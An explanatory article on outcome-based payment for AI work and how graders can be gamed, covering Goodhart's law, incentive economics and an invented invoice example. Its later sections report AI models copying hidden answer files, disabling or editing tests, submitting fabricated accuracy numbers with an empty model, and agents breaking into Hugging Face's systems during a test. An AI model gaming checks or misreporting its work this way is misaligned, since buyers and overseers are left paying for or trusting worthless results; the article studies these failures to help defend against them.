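# Gaming the graders that pay AI systems for completed work, and how hidden tests, changing graders and audits resist it

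## How an AI system is paid for accepted work

Under outcome-based payment for artificial intelligence, the buyer pays for each finished task rather than for access to a model, its running time or the amount of text it produces. For example, a support department pays for each customer question that an AI system settles, and a company pays for each program that works. Somebody or something has to decide whether the task is finished. When a task is priced at a dollar, a human inspector could easily cost more than the work, so an automatic procedure, called a grader, tends to make the decision, and payment depends on the result.

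A grader measures something that is easy to check, such as passed tests, as a stand-in for what the buyer wants. Where the two differ, a worker can get paid for satisfying the grader without doing the job. Operators have three main defences: tests that the worker never sees, graders that change over time, and audits to find worthless work. Markets that pay AI systems this way are new and have produced little direct evidence of how often such cheating happens. Most of what researchers know comes from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for AI systems), model training, human piece-work and economic theory.

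### From posting to payment

A job begins with a specification, a written account of what the finished work must do, and a price for work that meets it. The operator defines the grader and releases payment. The operator may be the buyer, the seller of the AI service or a marketplace between the two, and these parties have different reasons to make the grader strict. The worker is the AI system that does the task, together with whoever runs it and receives the money. The term covers both because the firm that collects the fee also picks the model, writes its instructions and decides how many attempts to make before submitting one.

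The worker then submits its work, such as a program, a report or a closed support conversation, and the grader determines whether the operator accepts it and pays. Some graders are software tests, which run a submitted program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. An end-state check examines only the result, for instance whether a booking now exists in the airline's database. An AI judge is a language model that grades the submission against written criteria. A mixed grader combines these methods, for example by running tests first and sending whatever passes to a judge.

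If the grader accepts the work, the operator releases the payment. If it refuses, the worker gets nothing and still bears the cost of the attempt. This is the main commercial difference from billing by the hour or by the amount of computation, where the buyer pays for failed attempts too. It also makes the worker's whole income from the job depend on one verdict. Some operators place the buyer's money in escrow with a neutral party until that verdict. A scheme may also let a buyer dispute the result if the accepted work proves useless, or let a worker dispute it if the grader refused good work.

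A grader can accept work that does not meet the specification (a false acceptance), so the buyer pays for a defective product. It can also reject work that does meet it (a false rejection), so an honest worker goes unpaid. Raising the pass mark alone usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

The proxy is what the grader measures, as distinct from the value the buyer wants. The specification falls between the two, since a program can meet it exactly and still be of little use if the buyer asked for the wrong thing. Gaming means raising the chance of acceptance in ways that do not raise the work's value to the buyer. It overlaps with false acceptance but is not the same. A worker that pads a good report with phrases an AI judge favours is gaming, even though the report deserved to pass anyway. If the tests miss a bug that a worker left by mistake, accepting the program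 is a false acceptance but involves no gaming. The definition of gaming leaves out intent because the buyer's loss is the same whether or not an AI system that copies the expected answers into its program "means" to cheat.

### Who charges this way

Payment for accepted work is most established in customer support. Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells an AI agent (a system that carries out several steps of a task on its own) called Fin, which answers customers' questions by chat and email. Fin launched in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved conversation. According to *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study by Stripe, the payments company that handles Intercom's billing, Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer resolved the issue. Intercom's current rules are broader. In the company's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Sher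 writes that a conversation counts as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory, for example by replying "Ok thanks", or leaves without requesting more help. For buyers who run Fin on another company's help-desk software, Fin's price rules count 24 hours of silence after the last reply as an assumed resolution.

So the grader uses the absence of a further request as a proxy for a solved problem. Sher acknowledges that if a customer is frustrated with an answer and just leaves, Intercom bills the buyer. But there is no charge when Fin detects frustration and hands the conversation to a human, and Intercom deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. The grader still counts a customer who gives up and telephones instead the same as a satisfied one.

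Intercom's pricing terms also show how a payment rule can favour one way of working over another. If the customer goes quiet after Fin's last message, Intercom charges 99 cents if that message was an answer and nothing if it was a clarifying question. A system tuned purely for revenue might therefore answer early when it should ask a question. In sales conversations, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin matches a prospect to the buyer's criteria and routes them onward, but 99 cents when Fin disqualifies the prospect. The buyer writes the criteria, but Fin applies them, so Fin's judgement can change the fee tenfold. Intercom would earn more by tuning Fin to exploit these rules, at least until buyers noticed, though none of this is evidence that it does so.

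Zendesk, a rival support platform, bills on a stronger check. It now waits 72 hours for any follow-up, then has a large language model read the conversation and judge whether the AI agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk charges for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions", but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained resolutions". An early complaint shows why a buyer might want such a check. In May 2024, a customer commenting under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* objected to a charge of $1.50 for conversations that people had simply left. By the customer's own unverified count, these made up about 60% of the "automated resolutions" in its data.

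In its press release promoting this pricing, Zendesk (2026) calls the evaluation model dedicated and its confirmation independent. The model may well be separate from the agent whose work it judges, but Zendesk sells the agent, runs the check and collects the fee. The check should catch conversations that customers abandon with their question plainly unanswered. It seems less likely to catch an answer that reads well but is false, because the model works from the transcript and the customer may take longer than 72 hours to discover the error. It will presumably also reject some conversations in which the customer left satisfied without saying so, and these false rejections cost Zendesk revenue. Buyers can check some of this themselves, because Zendesk lets administrators trace usage to a single ticket and see why a conversation was assigned to its tier, though it does not publish its actual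 prices.

A seller can report success on one proxy and bill on another. From 18 May 2026, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the automated resolution rate on a buyer's dashboard includes contained resolutions as well as verified ones, which Zendesk warns may raise the figure. Zendesk still bills only for verified resolutions, so a support manager who judged the AI agent by the dashboard would be using a looser grader than the one that determines the bill.

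There is less evidence about the large AI developers. According to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, OpenAI has in recent months let some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as handling support interactions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) dates the original story to 30 August 2026 and attributes it to one source familiar with the matter. The story is a press report about private contracts, not an announcement by OpenAI.

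The same account covers Salesforce, the customer-management software company, which negotiates custom contracts for its Agentforce AI and bases the charge on how much the AI raises a customer's revenue or cuts its costs. Revenue is much closer to what a buyer wants than a quiet customer is, and harder to fake. But Stripe warns in its guidelines on outcome-based pricing, as relayed by PYMNTS, that a rise in sales may come from a marketing campaign, a change in the product or the season, and that the customer can argue the AI did not cause it unless the contract fixes rules of attribution. The worker's own output is easy to attribute but may be easy to game, so an operator who chooses a measure closer to the buyer's profit gets better resistance to gaming but more disputes over who earned that profit.

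In all these cases, a buyer has one seller and relies on that seller's own grader. Open marketplaces, where many AI agents compete for posted jobs, are newer. OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened one in beta on 30 June 2026. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) describes one half where builders list agents with their services and prices, and another where users or agents post work and pay only on delivery. Buyers pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency. OKX announced escrow contracts for complex work and instant payment per call for standard services. It also gives each agent a single lasting identity, under which the agent builds a reputation across jobs.

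OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments*, which introduces the underlying payment protocol, promises that funds stay in escrow until someone has verified delivery, but it lists both escrow and dispute resolution as "coming soon". Castro (2026), in *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, reported the same a day after the launch. The marketplace had opened to developers after a closed trial with 50 service providers, and its early business was mostly small, repeatable calls such as market data and risk checks. These are sold at a set price per request, unlike a thousand-dollar job where payment depends on a verdict.

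OKX's software for agents shows how a job is meant to proceed. The instructions for its task monitor list notices for events such as the creation of a job, receipt of the deliverable and confirmation of a rejection. A job can end in completion, automatic completion, expiry or a refund. *Okx Agent Task*, an independent directory entry on Claude Marketplaces, describes evaluator agents in addition to the buyer's agent and the provider's agent. The evaluators vote on disputes, so a panel of AI systems would be the final grader of a contested job. They use a commit-reveal method, in which each evaluator submits a sealed vote and opens it only later, so that none can copy the others.

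*System for a Secure, Outcome-Based Synthetic Labor Market Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Kayande, 2026), so far only a proposal from Google, describes a market in which organisations buy outcomes from a pool of specialised agents and pay once the task is verified as complete. The work would run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that neither the machine's owner nor the agent's provider can read, so buyers could hand over confidential data. Google's research site lists the text as a 2026 patent, but it appeared on 24 March as a technical disclosure, and neither entry gives a patent number. The abstract takes for granted that outcomes can be verified. A sealed processor can help to prove which code ran on which data, but it cannot establish that the result was useful to the buyer, so the market would still need a grader.

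### Payment and training reward

Developers also use graders to train AI systems, and much of the evidence on gaming comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The same tests may determine payment for a job, but the money goes to the firm that runs the model and does not itself change the model's parameters. The firm decides what to do differently next time. It can switch to another model, rewrite the instructions, submit the best of ten attempts, or train a new model on the record of what the operator accepted.

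Payment also affects which workers stay in the market. Suppose that no firm sets out to cheat, but some happen to run systems that cut corners the grader misses. Those firms have lower costs per accepted job, so they can underbid the others or expand faster. Over time, a larger share of submissions comes from systems that cut corners, even though no one trained a model to do so and no worker changed its behaviour. An operator that checks only whether individual workers are getting worse would miss this shift.

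Developers and sellers also have different interests. A developer whose model passes tests without doing the task has a defective product and wants to know. A firm that sells work to a stranger gains from every false acceptance, at least until its reputation suffers, the buyer invokes a refund clause or a court rules against it. These restraints have no close counterpart in a training run, so findings about gaming in one setting do not apply unchanged to the other. An experiment in which a trained model games its tests shows that the model can do so. How often paid workers would do it depends on prices, competition and what happens to those who get caught.

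### The invoice job

In an invented example, an operator wants programs that turn invoices into spreadsheet rows, one program for each supplier's layout. It pays $10 for each program that its grader accepts. The grader consists of 20 tests, each an invoice with the rows that a correct program should produce. The operator publishes all 20 so that workers can see which columns and date formats it expects.

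A program that actually reads invoices costs the worker $4 to write, mostly for computation, and is worth $15 to the buyer, who pays $10 for it. For $1, the worker can instead write a program that recognises the 20 published invoices and prints their published answers. That program is worth nothing to the buyer because it fails on the first new invoice.

| | Honest program | Gamed program |
|---|---|---|
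| Price on acceptance | $10 | $10 |
| Cost to the worker | $4 | $1 |
| Worker's profit | $6 | $9 |
| Value to the buyer | $15 | $0 |
| Buyer's gain or loss | $5 gain | $10 loss |

Both programs pass all 20 tests, so the grader gives them the same verdict, and the worker that skipped the job earns $3 more.

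## Why paying on a test score rewards gaming

The worker that copies the invoice answers exploits a weakness that the British economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975. Writing about monetary policy, he observed that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to targets of every kind. In the invoice job, the regularity is that programs which pass all 20 tests usually read invoices well. It holds while nobody has a reason to write a program that only passes the tests, but a $10 payment for passing gives workers that reason.

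### How the score comes apart from the work

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, using a model that closely fits an automatic grader. In their model, a regulator cannot observe what it wants, so it sets a threshold on a proxy and permits whatever scores above it.

Selecting on a score also selects for luck, even if nobody cheats. If two invoice programs are equally good, the one that happens to suit the quirks of the 20 test invoices will score higher. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and it occurs with any inexact measure.

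Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes submissions outside the range in which the operator saw score and value rise together. Suppose the operator tried the grader on programs written by human contractors and found that those that passed on 20 test invoices nearly always worked. A worker that generates 10,000 candidates and keeps whichever passes may submit something no contractor would write, such as a set of special rules that works on those 20 invoices and few others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and the regressional variant to interpolation. It describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the optimisation gets stronger.

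In causal Goodhart, the operator's own intervention breaks the link between score and quality. If the operator returns each failed program with the correct row for the test it failed, workers will patch that row. The pass rate rises, but the programs read new invoices no better than before. Rewarding a feature that merely accompanies good work has a similar effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a grader may learn to favour length, and selecting on its score then produces longer answers of the same quality.

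Copying the answers is an example of adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent with its own goals makes the metric stop tracking what the regulator wants. When the regulator creates those goals by paying on the metric, Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill. In their model, the agent finds something that affects the metric but that the regulator ignored because it had never varied. For the invoice grader, this is whether a program recognises the test invoices. No program did so before the operator started paying, so the operator's earlier data could not have shown that this affected the score.

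*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of this scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the original law does not seem to have been about the regressional effect. The second objection seems right for paid work. If a program passes by luck, the worst result is that the test accepts a bad program, and the worker has not gamed anything. But the regressional case is the only one simple enough to calculate by hand, and it gives a baseline for the others.

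### How much of a high score is error

Suppose a submission's score is its value to the buyer plus an error. The value and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero, where a value of zero represents an average submission. The operator sees only the score and wants to estimate the value from it.

With normal distributions, the best estimate is a fixed fraction of the score. The right fraction leaves a remainder, value minus estimate, that has no correlation with the score, since any leftover correlation would be information the operator had failed to use. That makes the fraction equal to the covariance of value and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of the value, the covariance is just the variance of the value, and the variance of the score is the sum of the two variances:

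expected value given score x = x × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error))

If the value and the error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a score of 3 implies an expected value of 1.5. The other 1.5 is, on average, error. If the error has only a quarter of the variance of the value, the same score implies an expected value of 2.4.

Making more attempts and submitting the one with the highest score raises both the value of the submitted work and the error in its score. Suppose value and error each have a standard deviation of 1. If a worker submits the highest-scoring of ten attempts, its score will average about 2.2 and its value about 1.1. With 100 attempts, the averages are about 3.5 and 1.8. The buyer gets less value than the score, but still gets more when the worker makes more attempts. An operator who knows the two variances can discount the score and set the price accordingly.

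Raising the pass mark can lower the average value of the work that passes if the grader can make very large errors, even rare ones. Suppose that one submission in 1,000 happens to trigger a fault in the grader that adds 10 points whatever the work is worth. With a pass mark of 3, about 1,700 ordinary submissions out of 100,000 pass, along with the 100 that trigger the fault, and the average value of the passing work is still about 1.7. With a pass mark of 6, only about one ordinary submission passes, along with nearly all of the 100 that trigger the fault, so the average value is close to zero.

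With a single fault of fixed size, a pass mark of 13 would begin to select good work again from among the submissions that trigger it. If the error is heavy-tailed, there is no such escape. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, so beyond every fault there is a larger one that is not much rarer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in this case, as the pass mark rises without limit, the average value of what passes falls back to the average of all submissions. Selection ends up achieving nothing. The proof assumes that:

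- value and error are independent, and value has a finite average;
- the error is subexponential, meaning roughly that when two errors add up to a very large number, one of them is nearly always responsible for it;
- the tail of the error is sufficiently heavier than the tail of the value.

If the error's tail instead thins out fast enough and value has no upper limit, the average value of the work that passes grows without bound as the pass mark rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same sum of goal and error but finds a worse outcome when the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's. Score and goal are then negatively correlated among the top scores, so a buyer would do better to avoid the highest scorers.

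How far this applies to a paying grader depends on the assumptions, and Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice. They also show why light tails alone are not enough. In one of their constructed cases, the grader makes errors only on middling submissions, those whose value is within one standard deviation of the average. These errors are normally distributed, with mean zero and twice the standard deviation of the values. A very high score then almost certainly belongs to a middling submission with a lucky error, so the expected value cannot rise much past one standard deviation above average, however high the operator sets the bar.

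They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, and a flat price is bounded. Once a modest error is enough to pass, a worker earns nothing extra by making an enormous one. This limits how large an error is worth seeking, but not how many submissions contain one. The answer table in the invoice job passes every time, so the buyer's loss depends on how many workers use it.

The same paper reports that scores from two open reward models, which are graders trained on human preferences, were consistent with light tails. That is mildly reassuring about those models, but it is little evidence about software tests, where a single overlooked shortcut can take a worthless program from no passes to 20.

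### Payment moves effort to what the grader measures

A paid worker chooses where to put its effort, and economists have studied that choice in human jobs for decades. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression to focus on the basic skills tested. The paper also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to questions on the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

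In their model, a worker divides effort among several activities and increases each one until the last unit costs as much as it earns. Where two activities compete for the same attention, higher pay for one raises the cost of attending to the other. For a worker indifferent to risk, or a measure free of noise, the best rate of pay for the measured activity is

value of one more unit of measured effort − (value of one unit of unmeasured effort × units displaced)

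Suppose that another unit of effort on the tested invoices is worth $10 to the buyer, but displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort on readable code and unfamiliar layouts, which is worth $12 a unit. The buyer gains $10 and loses $6, so the best rate for tested effort is $4 a unit. If the unmeasured effort were worth more than $20 a unit, any payment for tested effort would do harm.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if the work is worthless without some activity that nobody can measure, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even for a worker indifferent to risk. They use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include bonuses for finishing on time, though commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so rewarding speed is less dangerous for them.

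A fixed wage works in the economic model because workers willingly do some work without any incentive and direct that effort as the employer asks. That fits a teacher or a builder better than a firm that pays for each unit of computation. If the firm gets the same fee whatever it delivers, it can save money by running a cheaper AI model for less time. The diagnosis therefore applies to AI work more easily than the remedy of a fixed wage. Their other observation, that manufacturers who pay by the piece usually monitor quality carefully, seems more useful to an operator.

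Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studies contracts that pay on something other than the employer's objective. Such contracts generally fail to produce the best achievable effort, even when the worker is indifferent to risk. How well they do depends on how the effects of the worker's actions on the measure relate to their effects on the objective. Even if test scores predicted usefulness almost perfectly across a thousand past invoice programs, the operator could not learn anything from that about copying the answers, which raises the score to 20 but adds no value.

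For this reason, Prendergast (1999), reviewing work on incentives in firms, expected employers to avoid explicit performance contracts for complex jobs in which workers have many ways to shift their effort. Sellers of AI work are doing the opposite by extending payment for accepted work from password questions to whole programs. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same economics to AI agents and argues that the structure of their performance metric is unusually transparent. A software operator can list exactly what its tests check, as can any worker who sees them, whereas a school board can only guess how teachers will respond to a new exam.

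### What makes a proxy hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a proxy could be safe against any amount of optimisation. It defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions), A and B, such that the proxy ranks A strictly above B while the true reward ranks B strictly above A. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

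One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. Rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom is safe, because a set of rooms that scores higher than another is never worth less to the owner. Rewarding it for only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two together are worth more to the owner.

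By this definition, the two programs in the invoice job do not make the grader hackable, because they tie at 20 passes each. But the worker maximises profit, so it prefers the gamed program, which makes $9 in profit and has a value of $0, to the honest one, which makes $6 and has a value of $15. An operator's score could therefore pass the formal test while the payment scheme fails it, because one way of getting the score is cheaper.

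The main theorem concerns sets of policies with room for small variations in every direction, such as the set of all policies that assign probabilities to actions. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value.

A pass/fail grader can give a higher score to a worker who provides less value. Suppose a perfect program is worth $15, a nearly correct one $5 and a broken one nothing, and the grader accepts only perfect programs. If each worker always delivers the same kind of program, a less valuable worker never passes more often than a more valuable one. But a worker who delivers a perfect program one time in five and a broken one otherwise passes 20% of the time and provides $3 of value on average, while a worker whose programs are always nearly correct never passes and provides $5. Language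 models choose their words by probability, so they can always produce mixtures like this.

With a finite list of policies, there is always some proxy that differs from the true reward, still ranks some policies above others and cannot be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result. The policies' records of how often they take each action in each situation must not all lie on a single line.

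The impossibility theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not whether a worker will find it or how much it would harm the buyer. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also covers harmless disagreements, so a grader that overlooks an excellent program nobody would have written counts as hackable, just like one that pays for copied answers.

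*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to what a buyer cares about. It assumes that the proxy and true reward are correlated under a base policy, meaning ordinary behaviour. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this less strict than the earlier definition. If ordinary invoice programs are worth $12 on average and a worker that maximises the score delivers an answer table worth nothing, the grader is hackable by this standard too. If the best-scoring program were worth $13, the grader would not be hackable, even if it ranked a few programs in the wrong order.

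### The model, the developer and the market

How much optimisation a grader has to withstand depends partly on who is optimising. Within one job, the model optimises by reading the specification, trying a program, looking at the results and trying again. The payment for the job limits this search, since nobody will spend $50 on computation to earn $10, and whatever the model discovers may be lost when the job ends.

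A developer who trains on past verdicts makes such discoveries permanent. Suppose that 3% of a model's attempts copy the answers and always pass, while its honest attempts pass 60% of the time. Copied programs then make up nearly 5% of the accepted work. If the developer trains a new model to reproduce the accepted work, and repeats this with each new model, more than half of all attempts will be copies after seven rounds. Real training is messier, but in this example copying spreads without anyone wanting a cheating model, because the developer treats acceptance as evidence of good work.

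Developers often train a model with a penalty for drifting from the original. Kwa and colleagues show that this can also fail when the grader's error is heavy-tailed. A model that barely drifts can reach any average score by gaming the grader very rarely for enormous scores, without becoming more useful than the original. A flat price per job rules out enormous scores, so frequent gaming for modest gains is the greater worry for paid work.

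The market optimises too, because firms whose systems cut corners can underbid the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection as one form of the pressure behind Goodhart effects, and competition for jobs works in a similar way. An operator who takes bids for the invoice job has no reason to refuse the cheapest program that passes. As the price falls, profits change as follows:

| Price | Honest worker's profit | Gaming worker's profit | Buyer's result if the program is honest | Buyer's result if it is gamed |
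|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6 | $9 | $5 gain | $10 loss |
| $5 | $1 | $4 | $10 gain | $5 loss |
| $3 | $1 loss | $2 | $12 gain, but no one offers it | $3 loss |

Below $4, honest workers lose money on every job and leave, while gaming stays profitable down to $1. At $10, the buyer profits as long as fewer than a third of the accepted programs are gamed. At $3, the buyer could tolerate up to 80%, but all the accepted programs are gamed. The operator may still think $3 is a bargain, because programs keep arriving and passing all 20 tests.

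An operator can keep honest workers in the market by preventing the price from falling. Gaming is still $3 a job more profitable than honest work at any price, because the advantage comes from lower costs. A higher price also attracts more workers of both kinds.

Gaming workers displace honest ones only if the buyer cannot tell their programs apart. A buyer who runs each program on a few new invoices before paying will spot the answer table, and honest workers can then charge more than gaming ones. The argument also fails if honest work is cheaper than gaming. If a better model could write a real invoice reader for 50 cents, workers would have no reason to spend $1 faking one. But better models may also make it cheaper to find faults in graders, so it is unclear whether progress in AI will favor honest work or gaming.

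Reputation can protect honest workers as well, because a firm that expects years of business has something to lose. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) models how an ongoing relationship supports payment based partly on judgement. In the model, a more accurate objective measure can make the relationship more valuable, which gives the employer a stronger reason to keep its promises to pay based on judgement. An operator could likewise combine test results with the buyer's later experience. But a marketplace rating built only from the grader's verdicts repeats the grader's mistakes, so a worker with 10,000 accepted answer tables would have an excellent record.

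### When a proxy is good enough

All measures are imperfect, but most pay schemes still work when optimisation is weak. Schools give exams and shops pay commission despite the flaws in both measures. If test scores track usefulness closely enough, the remaining gap may cost less than a better grader would. In the normal case above, even a score that is half noise leads the buyer to better work, and a worker who tries ten programs before submitting one helps the buyer.

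When workers optimise hard for a test score, a close correlation between score and quality in past data is not enough, because the workers who produced those data had not searched for the exceptions. The operator needs to know which accepted submission would be most profitable for someone who searched hard, and whether the buyer would still want to pay for it. The grader can have faults as long as finding and using them costs more than doing the job. In the invoice example, a way round the tests is no threat if it costs more than $4 a program and honest programs pass reliably.

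That margin is easy to overestimate, because a worker can use the same fault many times. Suppose the operator repairs the obvious shortcut, and finding a subtler one costs $400, but each gamed program still costs $1 after that. Over 100 jobs, gaming costs an average of $5 a program, which is more than honest work. Over 200 jobs the average falls to $3, so gaming is cheaper unless the operator changes the grader before then.

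## Ways to pass a grader without doing the work

A worker in the invoice job can copy the published answers because it knows what the tests contain. Hiding the tests would stop that, but a worker can still get paid for work it has not done in other ways, each of which relies on a failure in a different part of the grading process. The table lists six, with an invented example of each from the invoice job.

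| What fails | What the worker does | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| The tests leave something out | Writes a program that ignores refunds, because no test invoice contains one | A program that gets some totals wrong |
| The worker knows the test inputs | Prints the 20 published answers | Nothing usable |
| The answers are within reach | Finds the expected rows for secret invoices on the test machine and copies them | Nothing usable |
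| The worker can change the tests or the machine that runs them | Makes every test report a pass | Any program at all |
| An AI judge trusts what it reads | Sends half a program with a confident report that it is complete | Half a program |
| The recorded outcome is not the real one | Relies on a rule that the buyer pays unless it complains within a day | Errors that come to light at the end of the month |

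### What CAISI found in its own tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, searched its logs of past benchmark runs for cheating. An AI tool read the logs, and human reviewers confirmed each successful case. In a November 2025 overview of the results, Hamin and Edelman divide the cases into two kinds. In solution contamination, a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic grading to score highly without doing the intended task.

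| Benchmark | What models did | Kind | Share of runs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found walkthroughs or answers online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code that already had the fix | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code so that the tests passed | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
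| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks through known software flaws) | Crashed the target server without using the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.80% |

The shares are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases. They also appear to count all runs, including failed ones. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found five solutions fitted to the tests, all from OpenAI's o4-mini. Five models each tried 498 tasks once, so the five cases are 0.2% of 2,490 runs. A payer would want the share of accepted runs, which is higher. If 40% of the CVE-Bench runs had passed, for example, the 4.8% would be 12% of the passes.

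The CVE-Bench figure is high because a few of its 15 tasks had loopholes that several models found. An agent is supposed to attack a server through a particular flaw, but the grader checks only for an effect, such as the server no longer responding, which the agent can also cause by overloading the server. In a market, every worker who took the job could exploit a loophole like this.

Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle from clues in its wording, and none succeeded. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the review is better evidence of which shortcuts exist than of how often current systems take them.

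### What the tests leave out

When a test checks only part of the work, a worker can pass by delivering only that part. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to train a machine-learning model in five steps, then submit the model with a report on its accuracy. The automatic check confirmed that the model file existed and that the report contained three numbers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the check's code, made up plausible numbers, submitted an empty model file and passed. Thaman detected this by recomputing the results on hidden data.

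Some graders have checks so weak that agents can score over 80% by submitting blank templates or the original files unedited, according to *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers.

A test may also run too early to show whether a repair will last. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair failing computer systems, counts deliberately substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting repair as an exploit. If a grader checks only that the service is running, an agent can pass by restarting it, and the buyer's system may fail again the next day.

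End-state checks have a similar weakness because they ignore how the worker reached the result. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose final results had earned a perfect score. In 48 of them, the agent had broken at least one required procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such results "corrupt success". For example, an airline's database might show the right booking even though the agent never asked the passenger to confirm the change. The airline could fairly complain if it cares about confirmation, but the skipped step may have been carelessness rather than an attempt to game the check.

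### Known tests and ready-made answers

One of the few cases from a market that pays AI workers comes from Bittensor, a network that rewards participants with its own cryptocurrency. One contest on the network pays for the best AI shopping agent, and everyone could see its tests. Schilbe reports in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* that agents that did no shopping took over the leaderboard within weeks. They matched each query to a stored product number and scored over 90%. When the organisers began to block stored answers, some contestants disguised theirs with a simple cipher.

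An agent like that is useless to a shopper who wants anything outside the test set. Schilbe, who helped build the contest, does not say how many contestants cheated, so the account shows only that some paid workers do this. Schilbe does not blame the contestants, saying they were "optimizing for the incentive we gave them".

A submission can be tailored to the tests without hardcoding the answers. In one of CAISI's SWE-bench cases, o4-mini had to fix a bug that triggered a built-in check. It disabled the check instead, so the tests passed but the bug remained.

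Even if the tests are secret, an agent may still find the answers. Thaman asked agents to search a large log for records that met certain conditions, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. Once Thaman removed the file, o3 did the job honestly, so it had been capable of the work and had taken a shortcut. Shi and colleagues saw an agent open the file of expected answers for two financial risk reports and copy the text word for word.

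Answers on the open internet are harder to remove. CAISI cites an earlier finding by Scale AI that models searched the web for the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many of these benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

Looking up an answer always spoils a benchmark, but it does not always harm a buyer. Suppose a company pays for a bug fix and the worker finds one that the software's maintainers have already published. If the worker installs it and the licence allows this, the company gets everything it paid for. Looking up answers harms the buyer when they exist only for the test cases. A buyer who tries out a worker on 50 old cases before trusting it with 5,000 new ones learns nothing if the worker looked up all 50.

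### Changing the grader

A worker with access to the tests, or to the machine that runs them, may be able to change the verdict directly. Any work can then pass, because the verdict no longer depends on it. CAISI quotes METR, which evaluates AI models, as reporting in January 2025 that models were trying to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, often successfully. Shi and colleagues mention an agent that was supposed to beat a chess program and instead edited the board position until its opponent resigned.

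An agent may pass without doing the work if it can change the tests or control the machine that grades it. ddkang notes in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that an agent could overwrite the test files on SWE-bench Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance programming jobs. Models in CAISI's runs also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but gained nothing because the scoring system restores the original files before grading. Grading on a separate machine helps only if that machine is secure. In an earlier version of *Incident-Arena*, an agent exploited a flaw in the environment that let it run its own commands on the grading machine.

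In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

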